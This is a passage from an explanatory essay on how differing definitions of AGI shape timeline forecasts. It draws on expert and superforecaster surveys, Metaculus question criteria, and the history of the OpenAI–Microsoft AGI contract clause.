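Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* described those results as coming soon. It also explained that the survey keeps all its alternative wordings because the wording had affected earlier answers.

### What the forecasts of 2026 require

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about a much more exact threshold. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

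The two best-known leaders of Google DeepMind expect AGI much sooner, but they mean different things by it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale, which runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Legg raised his estimate for minimal AGI to 65% in November 2026. In October, his fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis used "AGI" to mean AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The table also includes an earlier survey by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had made predictions about 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

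| Forecaster | What the system must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | Cover all of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
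| Hassabis | Have the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project's respondents | Be better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The panel's threshold is stricter than a label such as "expert-level" would suggest. A system that outperformed top lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if it fell short in one occupation, such as interior design. The cost limit also excludes some impressive results. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost roughly 26 times as much per game as the human testers received. If those games were a job, Astra would do it very well but cost too much to meet the threshold.

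The dates of 2050 and 2047 also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave a probability of 80%. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if it rises steadily between those dates. This figure is rough because it combines medians from questions that the panelists answered separately.

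The event the panel predicted also differs slightly from the arrival of AGI. It occurs when more than half of the panelists agree that a system meets the definition. A system could meet it for a year before most of them were convinced, or a majority could be wrong. A footnote to the institute's post adds to the uncertainty by describing the threshold as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This threshold requires a higher level of performance than the 90th percentile but doesn't require it in every occupation.

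### How much of the gap is definition

The experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so the three-year difference between their dates comes from different beliefs about progress. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Both of his forecasts rest on the same beliefs, so that gap comes entirely from the different thresholds.

The gap of about 20 years between Hassabis and the expert panel must come mostly from different beliefs about AI progress, not different definitions. Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Very few professionals at the 90th percentile could do that, so his threshold is harder to meet than the panel's. If the definitions explained the gap, his date would be later than the panel's, but it is earlier. The panel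 also has requirements about cost, commercial release and agreement among panelists. These could account for some of the gap, although 20 years would be a very long time for a company to make an Einstein-level system affordable.

Two forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ because the forecasters define AGI differently or because they expect different progress, and it is hard to work out exactly how much each contributes. In a simple case, two forecasters agree that an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by 14 points a year from its current 174. One says AGI begins at 188 and expects it in one year, while the other says it begins at 230 and expects it in four. They expect the same progress, so the three-year difference comes entirely from the 42 points between their thresholds (42 ÷ 14 = 3).

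Now suppose that other forecasters expect the index to rise by only seven points a year:

| | AGI begins at 188 | AGI begins at 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Index rises 14 points a year | 1 year | 4 years |
| Index rises 7 points a year | 2 years | 8 years |

A forecaster with the low threshold and the fast rate expects AGI in one year, while one with the high threshold and the slow rate expects it in eight. The gap would shrink by three years if both used the high threshold, or by six if both used the low one. The definition therefore accounts for either three or six of the seven years, depending on whose rate of progress is used. People who expect slow progress have more reason to care about the exact threshold, because they expect each extra point to take longer.

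Real forecasters can also disagree about how a benchmark score relates to the threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. It also notes that better benchmark scores may or may not lead to broader effects on society. Two people could thus agree on the definition of AGI and on next year's scores but disagree about whether a score of 188 means a system can do an office job or only that it is good at tests.

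The expert panel's beliefs may already be out of date. The institute asked the experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the experts expected by December had therefore already happened by May.

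The survey also came before ARC Prize reported Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. After that result, a panelist could reasonably forecast an earlier date without changing the definition. Legg's estimate for minimal AGI rose from 50% to 65% in this way, assuming he used the term the same way both times.

### Metaculus sets the tests in advance

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, avoids some later arguments by writing down what will decide a question before anyone answers it. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a user called Anthony opened in January 2020, has four tests:

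- Pass a conversation test of the kind that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots.
- Do well on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.
- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data.
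- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

By February 2026 only the game was left, according to a count by Ethan Mollick in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation test, GPT-3 with the schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, so by this count no single model had passed all three, although a newer model presumably could. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

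Between August and October 2025, the median forecast moved from 19 April 2027 to 17 October 2027, even though AI was improving. One possible reason is that developers have little to gain from training a modern system on an Atari game from the 1980s, in which case the date depends partly on whether anyone runs the test.

Metaculus has also changed the title of this question, which was earlier called *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Anyone who quoted the forecast under that title would have reported a date for AGI, although the tests covered chatting, pronouns, school mathematics and one video game. The newer label, "weakly general", describes the tests better. Because a title can mislead in this way, a reader should look up the tests before comparing two forecasts.

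A second question uses harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy from March 2026. A single unified system must do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour conversation test that allows text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine.
- Control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions.
- Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields.
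- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

In February 2025 the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2026 to 2038. By March 2026 the median had moved to September 2032, and no system had met all the question's tests.

This date is about 18 years earlier than the expert panel's, even though the panel excluded physical work and Metaculus requires a robot. The Metaculus tests cover a few demanding tasks, while the panel's threshold covers every non-physical occupation. A single demonstration is enough to pass the conversation and model car tests. A company might therefore pass by connecting a language model to a robot that is good at assembling model kits, even if the combined system could not run a small shop.

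The word "unified" should prevent the crudest version of this, but somebody has to decide whether a language model with a robot controller attached is one system. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the betting site Manifold, addresses the wider risk. When the page was copied, the market gave a 76% chance that the first system to pass Metaculus's tests would not be AGI in the judgement of the market's creator. The market was very small, so the figure is weak evidence. The market also replaces four fairly clear tests with one person's feeling about whether the term "AGI" fits.

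The tests could also wrongly reject a general system. Suppose a company builds an AI that can do any office job as well as a good employee, but nobody connects it to a robot. It would meet many definitions of AGI but leave the Metaculus question open for years. Harder tests reduce the risk of accepting a narrow system but make it more likely that a general one will be rejected over something that doesn't matter to the people who wanted the forecast.

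The AI Futures Project tries to avoid arbitrary tests by asking what a company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would fire its human software engineers rather than give it up. This threshold is not arbitrary, because it marks the point where AI is worth more to the company's programming than its human programmers are. But no company is likely to face such a choice, so outsiders would have to rely on what its managers said they would do.

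### Whether a vague destination is good enough

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a vague destination whose exact location matters only on arrival. A family driving from Los Angeles to New York can set off without deciding between Manhattan and Brooklyn. The choice makes almost no difference to the first 2,000 miles, so arguing about it in Arizona would waste time.

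The comparison is a good reply to the claim that nobody can forecast or prepare for AGI without an exact definition. If two reasonable thresholds are three years apart and both are about 40 years away, a government can make the same plans for either. If the nearer one is two years away, the same three-year gap puts them in different terms of office. Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts fit the second case.

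The comparison works less well when the possible destinations are far apart. "New York" may mean the city or a town near the Canadian border, and a driver should find out which before the last few miles. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two questions that sounded almost the same. Anyone using those dates to plan pensions or schools would need to know which question each date answered long before any machine met either definition.

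### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

If a contract takes effect when AGI arrives, someone has to decide when that has happened. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for almost seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

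OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work, but the word "most" was open to dispute. OpenAI also stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one. Suppose the contract required OpenAI to pay Microsoft $5 billion a year until AGI. If two readings of the definition gave dates three years apart, the choice between them would change the total payment by $15 billion.

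The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

This profit test made sense in a contract because it protected the investors' expected return, but it was a poor measure of intelligence. Suppose two companies own identical systems. One has no competitors and can earn $100 billion, while the other has to match a rival's low prices and earns nothing. By this test, only the first company has AGI. A narrow system for selling advertisements might also pass.

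The test was also harder to apply than it might seem from the figure, because it concerned the ability to generate the profits. Accountants can add up what a company has earned, but they would have to forecast what its systems could earn, and OpenAI and Microsoft could disagree about that forecast as easily as about the word "AGI".

Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement did not name the experts or state their criteria. Scientific American asked how such a panel would decide, given how often people's standards for humanlike intelligence had changed. A joint statement by the two companies in February 2026 said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, so a definition existed, but the statement did not give its wording.

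A panel can settle a dispute even when its members cannot state an exact boundary, much as a jury can decide whether a driver was careless. It also takes the final decision away from the company that would benefit. But without published criteria, nobody else can check the panel's verdict or predict the next one, so the verdict would have been weak evidence in the wider debate about whether AGI had arrived.

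The October agreement also limited the effect of the panel's verdict. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A dispute over the definition could therefore affect those research rights for only a few years.

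On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud provider, although Microsoft remained its main one. The table compares the terms that had depended on AGI with their replacements.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 | Not exclusive, and lasting through 2032 |
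| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other clouds | Not before AGI, with some exceptions | Allowed |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |

Under the new terms, the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge agreed. The companies had switched to dates and a sum of money in place of a word whose meaning they might have to argue about.

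Four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the revenue-sharing agreement would have ended if the panel confirmed it. By September the payments no longer depended on whether Astra was AGI.
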